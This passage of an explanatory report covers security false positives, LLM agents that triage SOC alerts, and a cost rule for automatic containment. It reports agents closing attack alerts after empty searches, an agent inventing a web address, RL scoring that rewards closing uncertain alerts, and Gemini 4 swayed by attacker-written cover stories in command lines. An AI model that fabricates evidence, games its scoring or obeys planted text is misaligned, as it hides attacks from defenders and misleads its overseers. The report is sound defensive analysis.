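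Tools can also wrongly flag outgoing mail. In December 2024, a change to Microsoft's outbound spam model caused it to flag legitimate messages (AppRiver, *Users' outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam*, 2024). A customer waiting for a reply may then think the sender is careless or untrustworthy.

Blocking a system file does far more harm because it locks staff out of their computers. If one of those computers runs a production line or takes orders, that work stops too. AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows* argues that false alarms can disturb work as much as malware does. That was true of the McAfee incident, but a misplaced newsletter causes little disruption.

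Some wrong verdicts create work for the SOC. In September 2025, a Microsoft anti-spam service wrongly flagged more than 6,000 harmless links. Microsoft's *MO1148487* (2025) explains that administrators could also receive alerts that users had clicked on malicious links. An analyst would have had to investigate each alert or ignore it, and analysts who get used to ignoring such alerts could miss a click on a link that really is malicious.

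People may also expose information while trying to find out whether a block was right. Around the time of the Adobe incident, Microsoft's Defender XDR was wrongly flagging links to harmless documents in Adobe's cloud. Users submitted many of these links to ANY.RUN, a service that opens suspicious files in a sandbox and publishes the results from free accounts. BornCity reports that they uploaded more than 1,700 sensitive documents within a short time. ANY.RUN made the results private once it noticed.

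The longest-lasting harm may come from customers who weaken their own protection. Microsoft suggested that administrators could have created allow rules to keep Gmail messages out of junk folders. Such a rule may also let in phishing from Gmail accounts. It keeps working after the vendor has fixed the original fault and, like most exclusions in the Sigma rules, may stay in place for years. Other customers may abandon the tool, as the practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues said they would. A wrong block can therefore lead to a missed attack months later, though the link would be hard to trace.

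### The case for blocking anyway

Defenders of automatic blocking can fairly reply that it is the only realistic way to handle most spam and malware. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails a day, half of them spam or worse, and its filter has 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. It blocks 49,550 messages, 50 of them wrongly. Because unwanted mail is so common, 99.9% of blocks are correct. Checking every blocked message would take more than 500 full-time analysts at 12 messages an hour, or 17 even at ten seconds a message, and legitimate mail would wait in the queue with the rest.

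Human review might also make the results worse. Reviewers as error-prone as the unassisted analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial would release about 32 of the 50 legitimate messages, along with about 8,900 bad ones. Ordinary spam is probably easier to recognise than the emails in that trial, so reviewers should release fewer bad messages than this, but they would still need to be very accurate to do more good than harm.

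Blocking also prevents attacks that would otherwise halt work. In March 2026, hackers broke into Stryker, a medical equipment maker, and reset more than 200,000 of the company's devices across 79 countries. Order processing, production and shipping stopped for days, according to AV-Comparatives' announcement of its test results. A company that switches off automatic blocking to avoid another McAfee incident accepts more risk of an attack like this one.

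These arguments justify blocking individual messages and files without prior review. They give much less support to releasing new rules and models without review, because updates are far less frequent than verdicts. A vendor that sends out several updates a day can have someone examine each one, even if nobody could examine the millions of decisions that follow.

However, examining a change on paper may not be enough. McAfee and CrowdStrike both tested their software, but their tests did not match the conditions on customers' machines. CrowdStrike concluded that it should release such files in stages. Abnormal Security's 52 minutes also suggest that a vendor can limit the damage by watching for a sudden rise in blocks instead of waiting for customers to complain. That works best for errors large enough to change the totals. If a filter wrongly blocks a payroll program that only one customer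 uses, the vendor's figures will barely change, and only that customer's staff are likely to notice.

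## What happens when AI agents close alerts without review?

Agents that close alerts by themselves can clear most of a SOC's queue, but they also close alerts about real attacks, and people seldom discover those mistakes. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues found that five common designs closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the alerts that an attack had caused. Their own redesign closed only 3.1%, though nearly all the attack activity in the test was routine scanning of a website.

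### How an agent investigates

An agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that can also run searches and use other tools. When the clerk's laptop triggers an alert by contacting an unfamiliar server, the agent starts with the alert's text and a list of searches it may run. It might first look for other alerts from the same laptop in the past hour. If one of them mentions a script, it might search for that script on other machines, then look up who owns the server. After each result, the model chooses the next search. Once it has enough evidence or reaches a limit on searches, it closes or escalates the alert and writes an explanation.

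A classifier uses the same features to assess every alert. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes one that the security company Sophos uses for its customers. Most of its features record how analysts handled similar alerts over the past day, week and month, such as the share they thought worth investigating. If the evidence needed to judge an alert is in a log that none of the features cover, the classifier can't read it.

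An agent can, at least in principle, find evidence of an attack that the network traffic doesn't show. If an intruder reads a clerk's email with a stolen password, the traffic looks ordinary, but an agent with access to the staff calendar could discover that the clerk is on holiday. It will find this only if it decides to look and searches for the right thing.

A model that scores alerts without looking anything up can do worse than random selection. *CT0* (2026) tested a model on 1.59 million alerts from staged attacks. The model scored groups of alerts by their signatures and rough counts. If analysts had used those scores to choose about a quarter of the groups to review, they would have seen only 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks. Random selection would have shown them about a quarter, and ranking groups by the number of alerts would have shown them 42.4%.

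### Nobody complains about a closed alert

When an agent wrongly closes an alert about an intrusion on a clerk's laptop, the clerk carries on working, unaware of the intruder. By contrast, if a filter wrongly blocks a supplier's invoice, the supplier or the clerk may eventually ask where it went. The wrongly closed ticket looks like any other closed ticket, with a list of searches and a sensible explanation. It also enters the records as a harmless example, which may mislead the next model.

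The share of closures that are correct also hides the problem, because when most alerts are harmless, any tool can miss many attacks and still be right about most of the alerts it closes. Tsegai and colleagues tested five designs. The most accurate one missed 40.4% of attack alerts, yet about 92% of the alerts it closed were harmless.

Many attacks set off more than one alert, giving a SOC several chances to notice them. If an agent misses 40.4% of attack alerts and its mistakes are independent, it will close all five alerts from one attack only about 1% of the time. The mistakes may not be independent, though, because an agent that closes one alert for a bad reason may close the next four for the same reason. Some attacks also raise only one alert, as the cryptocurrency mining at Illinois did.

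### Five agents and 1,247 alerts

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH to test agents on whole investigations. The benchmark replays logs that the Austrian Institute of Technology recorded during staged attacks on test networks. The agent gets one alert and has to search the logs for any other information it needs. It can retrieve related alerts, search for a user or address, count alerts over a period, look for unusual patterns and look up a machine's name. It can't see the correct answers until it has decided.

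The main test used 1,247 alerts from a four-day scenario. The attack had caused 225 of them, and the other 1,022 were benign. Each of the five designs investigated every alert once, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table shows the results, with the redesign in the last row. (Some of the percentages come from calculations on the published totals.)

| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts missed | Alerts sent to people |
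|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | One pass with up to 3 searches | 40.4% | 10.8% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 51.1% | 14.0% |
| ReAct | Up to 5 searches, choosing each after seeing the last result | 51.6% | 9.9% |
| Self-Consistency | Three ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 54.2% | 8.5% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 70.2% | 10.9% |
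| AIDA (redesign) | Separate investigator, challenger and judge | 3.1% | 18.4% |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest of the five, did best. It raised about one false alarm in the whole test, and its main weakness was missed attacks. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert but missed far more attacks.

The designs often missed different alerts. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were caught by at least one design and 32 were caught by all five, so the logs usually held enough evidence for some agent to reach the right verdict. A SOC that ran all five designs and escalated every alert that any of them flagged would have missed the other 26 attack alerts (11.6%) and sent 27% of all alerts to people.

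These figures count individual alerts rather than attacks. Even Chain-of-Verification escalated 67 alerts from the same campaign, so an analyst would have learned that somebody was scanning the website. The miss rates matter more for an attack that raises only one or two alerts.

### Why the agents closed attack alerts

Tsegai and colleagues reviewed all 6,235 investigations and found three recurring problems. One was that the agents treated an empty search as a sign of safety. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. On benign alerts, whether an agent found records changed each design's closure rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

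A search can come back empty because nothing happened, but also because the agent misspelled a name, looked at the wrong hour or searched for something too specific. None of the five designs checked why a search came back empty. Empty searches explain only some of the 602 wrong closures across the five designs, since 211 followed investigations that found no records, while in the other 391 the agent found records and closed the alert anyway. Some attacks may also leave so little evidence that they cause both empty searches and wrong verdicts.

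Self-review also made verdicts worse. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts when it reread its own work, correcting 16 but making 79 wrong. In 74 of the 95 cases, it had found no new record and had only reinterpreted the evidence it already had. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned correct closures into false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification dismissed real attacks it had first caught, so the number it caught fell from 121 to 67 and the share of attack alerts it missed rose from 46% to 70%.

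Four of the agent designs also checked less before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though a person looks at every escalated alert and may never see a closed one. Chain-of-Verification, for example, averaged 1.68 searches that returned records before closing an alert and 2.55 before escalating one. Direct-Prompt showed no difference.

Language models may be generally inclined to accept reassurance. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had eleven model configurations look for security flaws in code, with notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. False notes that a safety check was present reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. The agents in ALERT-BENCH seem to have taken empty searches as the same kind of reassurance,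 although an empty search is not a false statement.

### A separate challenger and judge

The redesign, AIDA, divides the work among three language-model agents. An investigator requests searches, then must commit to a verdict and cite the evidence for it. A challenger sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. A judge then either decides or asks for another round of searches on a specific question, with a limit of three rounds. Ordinary software runs the searches and records each result, so the agents can tell an empty search from a failed one.

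AIDA also sets a higher standard for closing alerts than for escalating them. The judge can escalate an alert only with concrete evidence of an attack, and can close one only if there is evidence that the activity was harmless or the search was thorough enough to justify stopping. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, but attacks had caused 18.0%, so even a perfect agent would have sent nearly as many. Only about 12 of AIDA's 230 escalations were false alarms. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents. At that price, processing the 13,800 alerts a day left at Illinois, far more than its staff could read, would cost about $1,500 a day.

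The challenger and judge probably did not cause the fall in missed attacks. All 31 of the investigator's verdicts that they overturned were false alarms, so they never caught an attack that the investigator had missed. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the investigator working alone missed 4 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system. It raised five false alarms, compared with one for the full system, and processed less than a fifth as much text.

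The improvement in recall must therefore come from how the investigator works. It is instructed not to conclude that an alert is harmless just because it finds no supporting events, and to prefer escalation when the alert itself contains traces of an attacker's tool. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. Their comparisons do not separate the effect of these instructions from that of the new structure. If the instructions account for most of the improvement, a SOC could get much of the benefit by rewriting a prompt.

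### Routine scans and unfamiliar attacks

Most of the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH came from the kind of scanning that public websites attract every day. An intruder guessing at hidden folders caused 126 of them, and a scan for known flaws in WordPress, a program for running websites, caused 94. Of the other five, three came from a scan for open services and two from the intruder gaining an administrator's powers. AIDA missed four of these five. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate for such attacks, so the 3.1% miss rate describes almost only web scanning.

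The web alerts were also unusually easy to separate from the rest. Two detection rules for web server errors had raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. Software that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have missed five attack alerts, two fewer than AIDA, and raised no false alarms, although nobody could have known to choose those rules without seeing the answers. The test contained almost no harmless activity that looked like the attack, such as the broken links that set off the same errors on a live website. That kind of activity makes triage hard in a working SOC.

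Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA on one other scenario, with only 337 alerts, 20 of them from an attack that included password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 and raised two false alarms. With so few attack alerts, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 24%. For the missed alert, the investigator searched for a web address that the intruder had requested only once and found nothing beyond the original alert. The challenger and judge agreed to close the alert. The scenario comes from the same family of recorded attacks, so AIDA remains untested on logs from a real organisation.

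Results varied widely between models. The five original designs ran only on GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on five models that anyone can download, using the 300-alert test. Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1, missing 7% of the attack alerts. Gemma4 31B missed none but raised 31 false alarms. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest of the five, missed 39%, and Llama 3.1 8B missed 91%.

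A newer model still closed alerts for attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 4 reviewed alerts, and the events behind them, in a simulated company network. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 21 of 59 attack alerts. Detectors had caught 39 attacks, and the model closed every alert for 12 of them. When it could run its own searches, that number fell to nine, but it left nearly three times as many false alarms open.

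Canale's results improved when software decided beforehand which alerts Gemini could close. Alerts with a high risk score went straight to people, and only 25 of the 127 attacks that the detectors caught in three simulations depended on Gemini's verdict. Gemini missed none of those 25, but it missed 4 of 23 in three new simulations.

The same study has the most direct evidence about novel attacks. Canale trained a small language model on past alerts, leaving out ten types of attack. The model then wrongly closed 11% of alerts about familiar attacks and 36% of alerts about the unseen types. A second round of the same training cut these figures to 2% and 13%, so the model was still much more likely to close alerts about unseen types.

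Another kind of training made matters worse. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out verdicts and receives a score for each. Canale's scoring gave 1 point for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, 0.5 for sending an attack to a person and nothing for sending a false alarm. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, the expected scores are:

closing: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*

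sending to a person: 0.5 × *p*

Closing an alert scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4, so a model trained this way should learn to close an alert that it thinks has a 35% chance of being an attack. Across six runs, the trained model wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of alerts about unseen attacks. Canale considers the scoring a likely but unproven explanation. Under this explanation, the model would wrongly close alerts about unseen attacks most often because it gives them the lowest probabilities of being attacks.

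Agents also read text that attackers can write. In Canale's simulation, an attacker could put a cover story in a command line, such as a note that the site's engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 such cases when they had no cover story, and it closed 17% of the other 24 when they had one. A classifier that only counts how analysts treated similar alerts would not read the note.

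### Miss rates outside the benchmark

Few studies of working SOCs say how many attacks their systems miss. The table gives the available figures.

| System | Where it ran | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| AACT, a classifier | Sophos's customers, for six months | 1.36% |
| AACT | Staged attacks from the source ALERT-BENCH uses | 9.0% |
| CORTEX, a team of agents | Recorded investigations from working SOCs | Not reported, at most 36% |
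| Companion agent | Live tickets at one university | Not measured |
| Gemini 4 reviewing every alert | Canale's simulation | 36% |
| Five agent designs | ALERT-BENCH | 40.4% to 70.2% |
| AIDA | ALERT-BENCH | 3.1% |

AACT has by far the strongest record of real use. It processed about 3.1 million alerts in six months and closed 61% of them. Sophos estimated the miss rate by sending analysts some of the alerts AACT would have closed. The estimate, 1.36%, came to less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week, and all but two of the missed alerts came from events that had also produced other alerts. However, AACT predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert, so an attack that analysts would also have dismissed doesn't count as a miss.

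AACT could also handle new types of alert poorly. If a customer has never had a particular type, the software records that analysts have investigated 0% of those alerts there, the same value it gives a type they have always dismissed. Other features record how recently the type last appeared and how analysts handled it at other customers, which may compensate for this. Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge that a better starting estimate is possible, but do not report a miss rate for new types.

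On staged attacks, AACT missed 9.0% of attack alerts while closing about 95% of all alerts. The agents in ALERT-BENCH did much worse on similar data, but they had no training on it. AACT had learned from earlier alerts, with correct labels that arrived within about 16 minutes. A SOC with a long record of reliable verdicts may do better with a classifier than with an agent, at least for attacks like those in the record.

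In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tested a team of agents that escalates an alert if any member finds reason to. On recorded investigations, the team's F1 for alerts that needed action was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. They do not report recall, but an F1 of 0.78 requires recall of at least 64%, so the team missed at most 36% of those alerts. The headline result is a fall in the false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%, but the definition of that rate is unclear. They say they computed it on alerts the system judged not to need action, which, taken literally, would make it a rate of wrong closures.

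A measure that doesn't count missed attacks can make a poor system look perfect. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) compared three methods on 74,909 alerts that analysts had labelled at a working security operations centre. It scored each method mainly by the share of its escalated alerts that were benign, so software that escalated one real attack and closed everything else would get a perfect score of zero. One method did score zero at the main setting, but across all the alerts it ranked a real threat above a benign alert only 49% of the time, about the same as random ranking.

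These systems are difficult to compare with people. *SIR-Bench* (2026) gives a baseline in which more senior analysts detect 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. AIDA exceeded this baseline on its own test, but those analysts did not judge the same alerts.

### An agent that could not close tickets

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a more cautious approach. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in the university's SOC and built an agent that searches the logs and drafts a report but cannot change anything or close a ticket. Between April and July 2026, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets they chose.

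The analysts kept at least some of the agent's text on 98 tickets but kept its verdict on only 72. Most disagreements arose because the agent was unsure. It labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 were the same alert about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The agent couldn't rule out an attack, but the analysts knew that students at the university routinely set up such connections.

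In the seven cases of outright conflict, the agent's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. No analyst overturned any of the agent's 38 benign verdicts. All 38 may have been right, or analysts may have tended to accept reassuring verdicts, as they did in Microsoft's phishing trial. Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so the study doesn't show how many attacks both the agent and the analysts missed.

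The analysts caught errors that would have gone uncorrected if the agent had closed its own tickets. On 12 tickets, the agent's searches returned nothing and an analyst found the missing details by hand. The ALERT-BENCH agents tended to close attack alerts when their searches returned nothing. On another ticket, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The address looked like the rest of the evidence, and the analyst had to ask where it came from to discover that the agent had invented it.

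On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. Anyone who later searched the SOC's records for doubtful cases to recheck would miss these.

By the last two weeks of the study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

### Why practitioners now worry about over-reliance

Many of the 25 practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed for their August 2026 study worried about that kind of dependence. They said they increasingly feared missed attacks because people trust the model too much as they hand it more work.

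The practitioners suggested 15 uses for language models. Most were happy to use them for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat news, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They said the models lacked technical depth and knowledge of the organisation using them. The university's agent also lacked such knowledge when it could not judge the students' connections.

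The interviews may overstate how much practitioners worry about over-reliance. The interviewers asked everyone to argue against their own ideal workflow, then to rate five risks, including over-reliance. By contrast, participants kept bringing up attacks on the model itself, such as hidden instructions in the text it reads, although the interviewers had deliberately left these out.

Few of them expected their SOCs to keep agents out through caution. They blamed the models' current limits less on the technology than on their organisations' lack of readiness and people's overreliance on it. Even so, they were very willing to adopt the models and said competition left them little choice.

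## When should a tool act without waiting for a person?

A tool should act at once when waiting would do more harm, on average, than a wrongful block. Isolating a laptop often meets this test because staff can reconnect it in minutes, but cutting off a production server seldom does. The case for acting without a person is strongest at night, when attackers are busy and few analysts are working. Acting faster does not help, however, against a novel attack that the tool scores as benign.

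### Minutes to spread, days to steal

An intruder who has broken into one machine usually tries to reach others. Security companies call the time between first access and the first such move the breakout time. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average at 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, and the fastest at 27 seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) gives an average of 34 minutes for customers of ReliaQuest, another security company. The percentage changes since 2024 that the two companies published both imply an average of about 48 minutes that year.

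Attackers can steal data soon after gaining access. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 incidents, gives 72 minutes from first access to theft "in the fastest cases". KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) specifies that this figure is for the fastest quarter of intrusions, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. Most intrusions therefore took longer than 72 minutes to reach data theft.

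Human investigation takes about as long. In a survey for Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, respondents estimated an average of roughly 75 minutes per alert, and teams using AI reported saving about a third of their time. Even with that saving, at about 50 minutes per alert, the average intruder would spread before the analyst finished. An alert may also wait in a queue before anyone opens it. The survey figures are self-reported and were collected by a vendor.

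ReliaQuest claims a much wider gap, with containment averaging four minutes with AI agents and 16 hours by hand. Another copy of the same announcement gives the manual figure as "up to 16 hours on average", which is hard to interpret, so the comparison is too vague to use in a calculation.

Intruders look slower in Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 cases, mostly at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. The median intruder took 3.4 hours to target Active Directory, the Windows service that controls a company's accounts and permissions. Data theft typically came about 79 hours after the attack began. An analyst who needs 75 minutes could still prevent most of that damage, even if the intruder had already reached a second machine.

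However, the theft in these cases typically happened 1.9 hours before anyone detected the attack. Most of the delay came before there was anything to review, so automatic action would not have shortened it. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that intruders investigated by Google's Mandiant team went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days. Much of the time intruders gain comes from missed detection, although defenders of automation tend to quote the 29 minutes.

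Kutscher also reports that the median time between a first break-in and the hand-off to a second criminal group was 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. This figure does not measure how fast ransomware spreads. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original infection, so the second group can start work whenever it likes. A SOC that treats a minor infection as routine may therefore underestimate the risk of waiting.

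The best argument for automation is that many attacks happen when nobody is at work. Sophos found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside normal business hours, although 70% of the week falls outside those hours. The imbalance is greater between 11 pm and 3 am, which is only 17% of the day but had 37% of the attacks. A SOC without a night shift might leave an 11 pm alert until 8 am, a delay of about 18 times the average breakout time.

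### A hardened network with nobody watching it

Attackers may soon need fewer people, too. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that evaluates advanced AI models, tested whether models could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The two OpenAI models in the title broke in without human help in every run they completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

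The institute had planted a weak route in its earlier test networks, but not in this one. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. An attack that a model has just devised is less likely to closely match anything in a detector's training data, although its individual steps may still resemble known ones.

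The network had automated security controls, but no team to notice and respond to alarms. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits of the test. The network had no cloud systems or real users, and the AI Security Institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than intended, though no passwords. The institute had acknowledged that its earlier test networks lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts.

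In a median run, analysts would have had more than 15 hours to spot the intruder, if any alert had reached them, so the test does not show that human review is too slow. It does show that a capable attack can be cheap. Somebody with access to such a model could attack many companies at once, and each company's analysts might face a longer queue.

The incident reports can't show whether this has started, because they mostly describe 2025. Sophos confirmed only one use of generative AI by an attacker in that year's cases, and Kutscher did not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. Both judgements predate the models in the test.

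### The cost rule

Let *p* be the chance that some flagged activity is malicious. Let *C* be the cost of a wrongful block, and *L* the extra loss if the activity is an attack and the tool waits for a person. Acting at once costs *C* when the activity is harmless, or (1 − *p*) × *C* on average. Waiting costs *L* when the activity is an attack, or *p* × *L* on average. Acting is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

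*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose waiting for review lets an attack do an extra $50,000 of damage. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $2,000, the tool should act without waiting when the probability that the laptop is compromised is above about 4%. At that threshold, it breaks even by isolating 25 harmless laptops for every compromised one, because 25 × $2,000 is $50,000. If wrongly isolating a production server costs $200,000, the threshold is 80%, and the tool has to be right four times for every mistake to break even.

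Chowdhury and Tanvir use the same formula to decide which alerts to escalate to an analyst. They assume that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9%. Their rule uses the full cost of a missed attack in place of *L*. That makes sense when the alternative to escalating is closing the alert, but a team that used the full cost to decide every block would block too readily, because the alternative there is to wait for someone to read the alert.

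*L* therefore depends on the length of the wait. Suppose an intruder who reaches the company's main systems does $500,000 of damage. The table multiplies that amount by an assumed chance that the intruder gets there before an analyst steps in.

| Time until review | Chance of reaching the main systems first | *L* | Laptop threshold | Server threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1% | $5,000 | 29% | 98% |
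| 75 minutes | 10% | $50,000 | 4% | 80% |
| Overnight | 60% | $300,000 | 0.7% | 40% |
| Nobody ever reads the alert | 100% | $500,000 | 0.4% | 29% |

The probabilities are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The same alert can justify isolating a laptop at 3 am and leaving it connected at 11 am, when an analyst is free to investigate. A SOC whose analysts review alerts quickly can rely less on automatic action.

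The situation in the last row may be common. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. In practice, those ignored alerts get no response unless a tool acts on them automatically.

Teams should estimate *p* for each action rather than each alert, because several alerts can lead to the same action. On Axelsson's imaginary office network, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% had a precision of 17%, which seems high enough to justify isolating a laptop. But its 20 true alarms a day came from only two intrusions. If each intrusion involves one laptop, the tool isolates it at the first alarm, and the other nine bring no further benefit. If the 100 false alarms all concern different laptops, only two of the tool's 102 isolations, or about 2%, are justified. The isolations would cost the company $200,000 in disruption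 and save it $100,000.

The rule also counts the cost of each mistake separately. Isolating one laptop costs $2,000, but isolating 5,000 on the same morning probably costs far more than 5,000 times as much, because the help desk can't reconnect them all and the company may have to stop work. McAfee's 2010 update caused this kind of failure. A simple safeguard is a cap, such as 20 isolations an hour, after which a person has to approve each one. The cap could also delay the response to fast-spreading ransomware, so whoever sets it needs to make sure that someone is available to answer the requests.

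### What a wrong probability does to the rule

The formula requires the true probability, and a model's score may be far from it. The new malware family, for example, had a calibrated score of 0.1 when the true chance was 40%. If a wrongful isolation costs $10,000 and waiting costs $50,000, the threshold is 17%, so the tool would wait even though acting would be much cheaper.

No realistic cost estimate would make a tool act on an attack that its model confidently rates as harmless. The laptop model gave the database theft a one-in-a-billion chance of being malicious. If wrongly isolating the laptop costs $2,000, the company would have to value the extra loss at more than $2 trillion to justify isolating it at that score.

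Drift can also make *p* too high. For example, a software update might make thousands of ordinary laptops resemble compromised ones, so that the model scores each at 0.9. Whether the tool should still act depends on how wrong the score is and which machine it would isolate. The threshold for isolating a laptop is 4%, so doing so is still worthwhile even if the actual chance of attack is only 5%. Isolating the production server stops being worthwhile once the actual chance falls below 80%.

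A tool can act alone when a mistaken action would do little harm, even if its confidence scores are very overconfident. The scores need to be nearly right if a mistake would do serious harm. This is a better reason to have people approve actions on servers than any general claim about human judgement.

### What if the reviewer is wrong?

The cost rule assumes that a person who looks at the case will decide correctly. Suppose instead that the analyst would dismiss a fraction *h* of real attacks. If the tool acts first and the analyst reviews the action afterwards, the analyst will release some attackers whom the tool had stopped. Acting early saves *L* only when the analyst is right, so the threshold rises to:

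*C* / (*C* + (1 − *h*) × *L*)

In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw a correct "malicious" verdict still dismissed 12% of the phishing emails. Applying that error rate raises the laptop threshold from 3.8% to 4.3% and the server threshold from 80% to 82%, which makes little practical difference.

A fallible reviewer has the opposite effect if the alternative is a block that nobody reviews, because the analyst may dismiss a real attack that the tool would have blocked. If *M* is the loss from an attack that nobody stops, the cost of waiting on a real attack becomes (1 − *h*) × *L* + *h* × *M*. With *h* at 12% and *M* at $500,000, that is $104,000, and the thresholds fall to about 2% for the laptop and 66% for the server. The case for full automation is therefore stronger when an organisation's reviewers are poor.

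But *C* would probably rise too. Without review, a wrongly isolated laptop stays offline until its owner persuades somebody to reconnect it. If that raises *C* from $2,000 to $10,000, the laptop threshold returns to about 9%.

Human reviewers may also clear fewer than half of the harmless items a tool flags, since analysts in the same trial accepted 54% of the planted false "malicious" verdicts.

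### Lowering the cost of a mistake

A team can often change *C* or *L* more easily than it can improve the model. The obvious way is to choose reversible actions. Quarantining a file and deleting it both stop the file from running, but only quarantine lets an analyst put it back. Suspending an account instead of removing it has the same advantage. The reversal also has to work on a machine that the action has cut off from the network, which McAfee's failed to do in 2010.

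Narrower actions also help. Sophos attributes 67% of its cases to stolen or guessed passwords and other identity weaknesses. When a login looks suspicious, a tool can end the session and ask for a fresh login with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A wrongly suspected clerk loses a minute. If that minute costs the company $2 and *L* is $50,000, the threshold is 0.004%. The protection depends on the quality of the second proof, and 59% of the cases involved organisations that lacked one somewhere it mattered.

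Time limits reduce the cost of isolation. If isolating the production server for an eight-hour day costs $200,000, and the cost builds up evenly, half an hour costs $12,500. The threshold for isolating it drops from 80% to 20%. For a laptop at $2,000 a day, the threshold drops to about 0.25%. The analyst has half an hour to decide whether to extend the isolation before the server reconnects automatically. At night, when nobody is there to extend it, the intruder can wait for the server to reconnect. A time limit also saves very little when most of the cost comes at once, as in a chemical plant where half an hour offline might ruin a whole batch.

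Companies can also spend money in advance to make a block less harmful. A standby server that takes over when the main one goes offline might cut *C* from $200,000 to $20,000, which would lower the threshold to 29%. The case for automatic containment therefore depends partly on ordinary business continuity planning, which can happen long before anyone chooses a model.

Vendors can limit the damage from a bad change to a rule or model by releasing it in stages. Suppose a vendor with 10,000 customers sends a new rule to 100 of them and watches the number of blocks for an hour before sending it to the rest. A rule that blocks all mail with links would then disrupt 100 companies instead of 10,000. The other 9,900 get protection an hour later, which is a short delay even for flaws that attackers exploit within a day. To find large errors without disrupting anyone, a vendor can also run the rule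 at every customer with blocking switched off and count what it would have blocked.

Reviewing an action right after the tool takes it is usually the best of these arrangements. The tool isolates the laptop within seconds, so *L* is nearly zero, and an analyst reviews the isolation within ten minutes, so *C* stays low. This only works if there are enough analysts to keep up with the tool's actions. At 12 reviews an hour, one analyst can review 96 isolations in an eight-hour shift. If isolations come in faster than that, a backlog builds and reviews are delayed.

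Attackers can also exploit automatic blocking. An intruder who knows that a tool isolates a server when it sends strange traffic can generate such traffic to make the company take its own server offline. The alarm is correct, because the intruder's activity is malicious, but the isolation causes the damage. For such servers, a short or partial isolation is safer than a complete one.

### Automatic containment in use

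Microsoft's Defender XDR, which combines security data from laptops, accounts, email and cloud applications, has a feature called automatic attack disruption. According to Microsoft, the software first joins related alerts into one incident, so that it evaluates the whole sequence instead of a single suspicious event. When it has high confidence that an attack is in progress, it contains the machines or accounts involved without waiting for an analyst.

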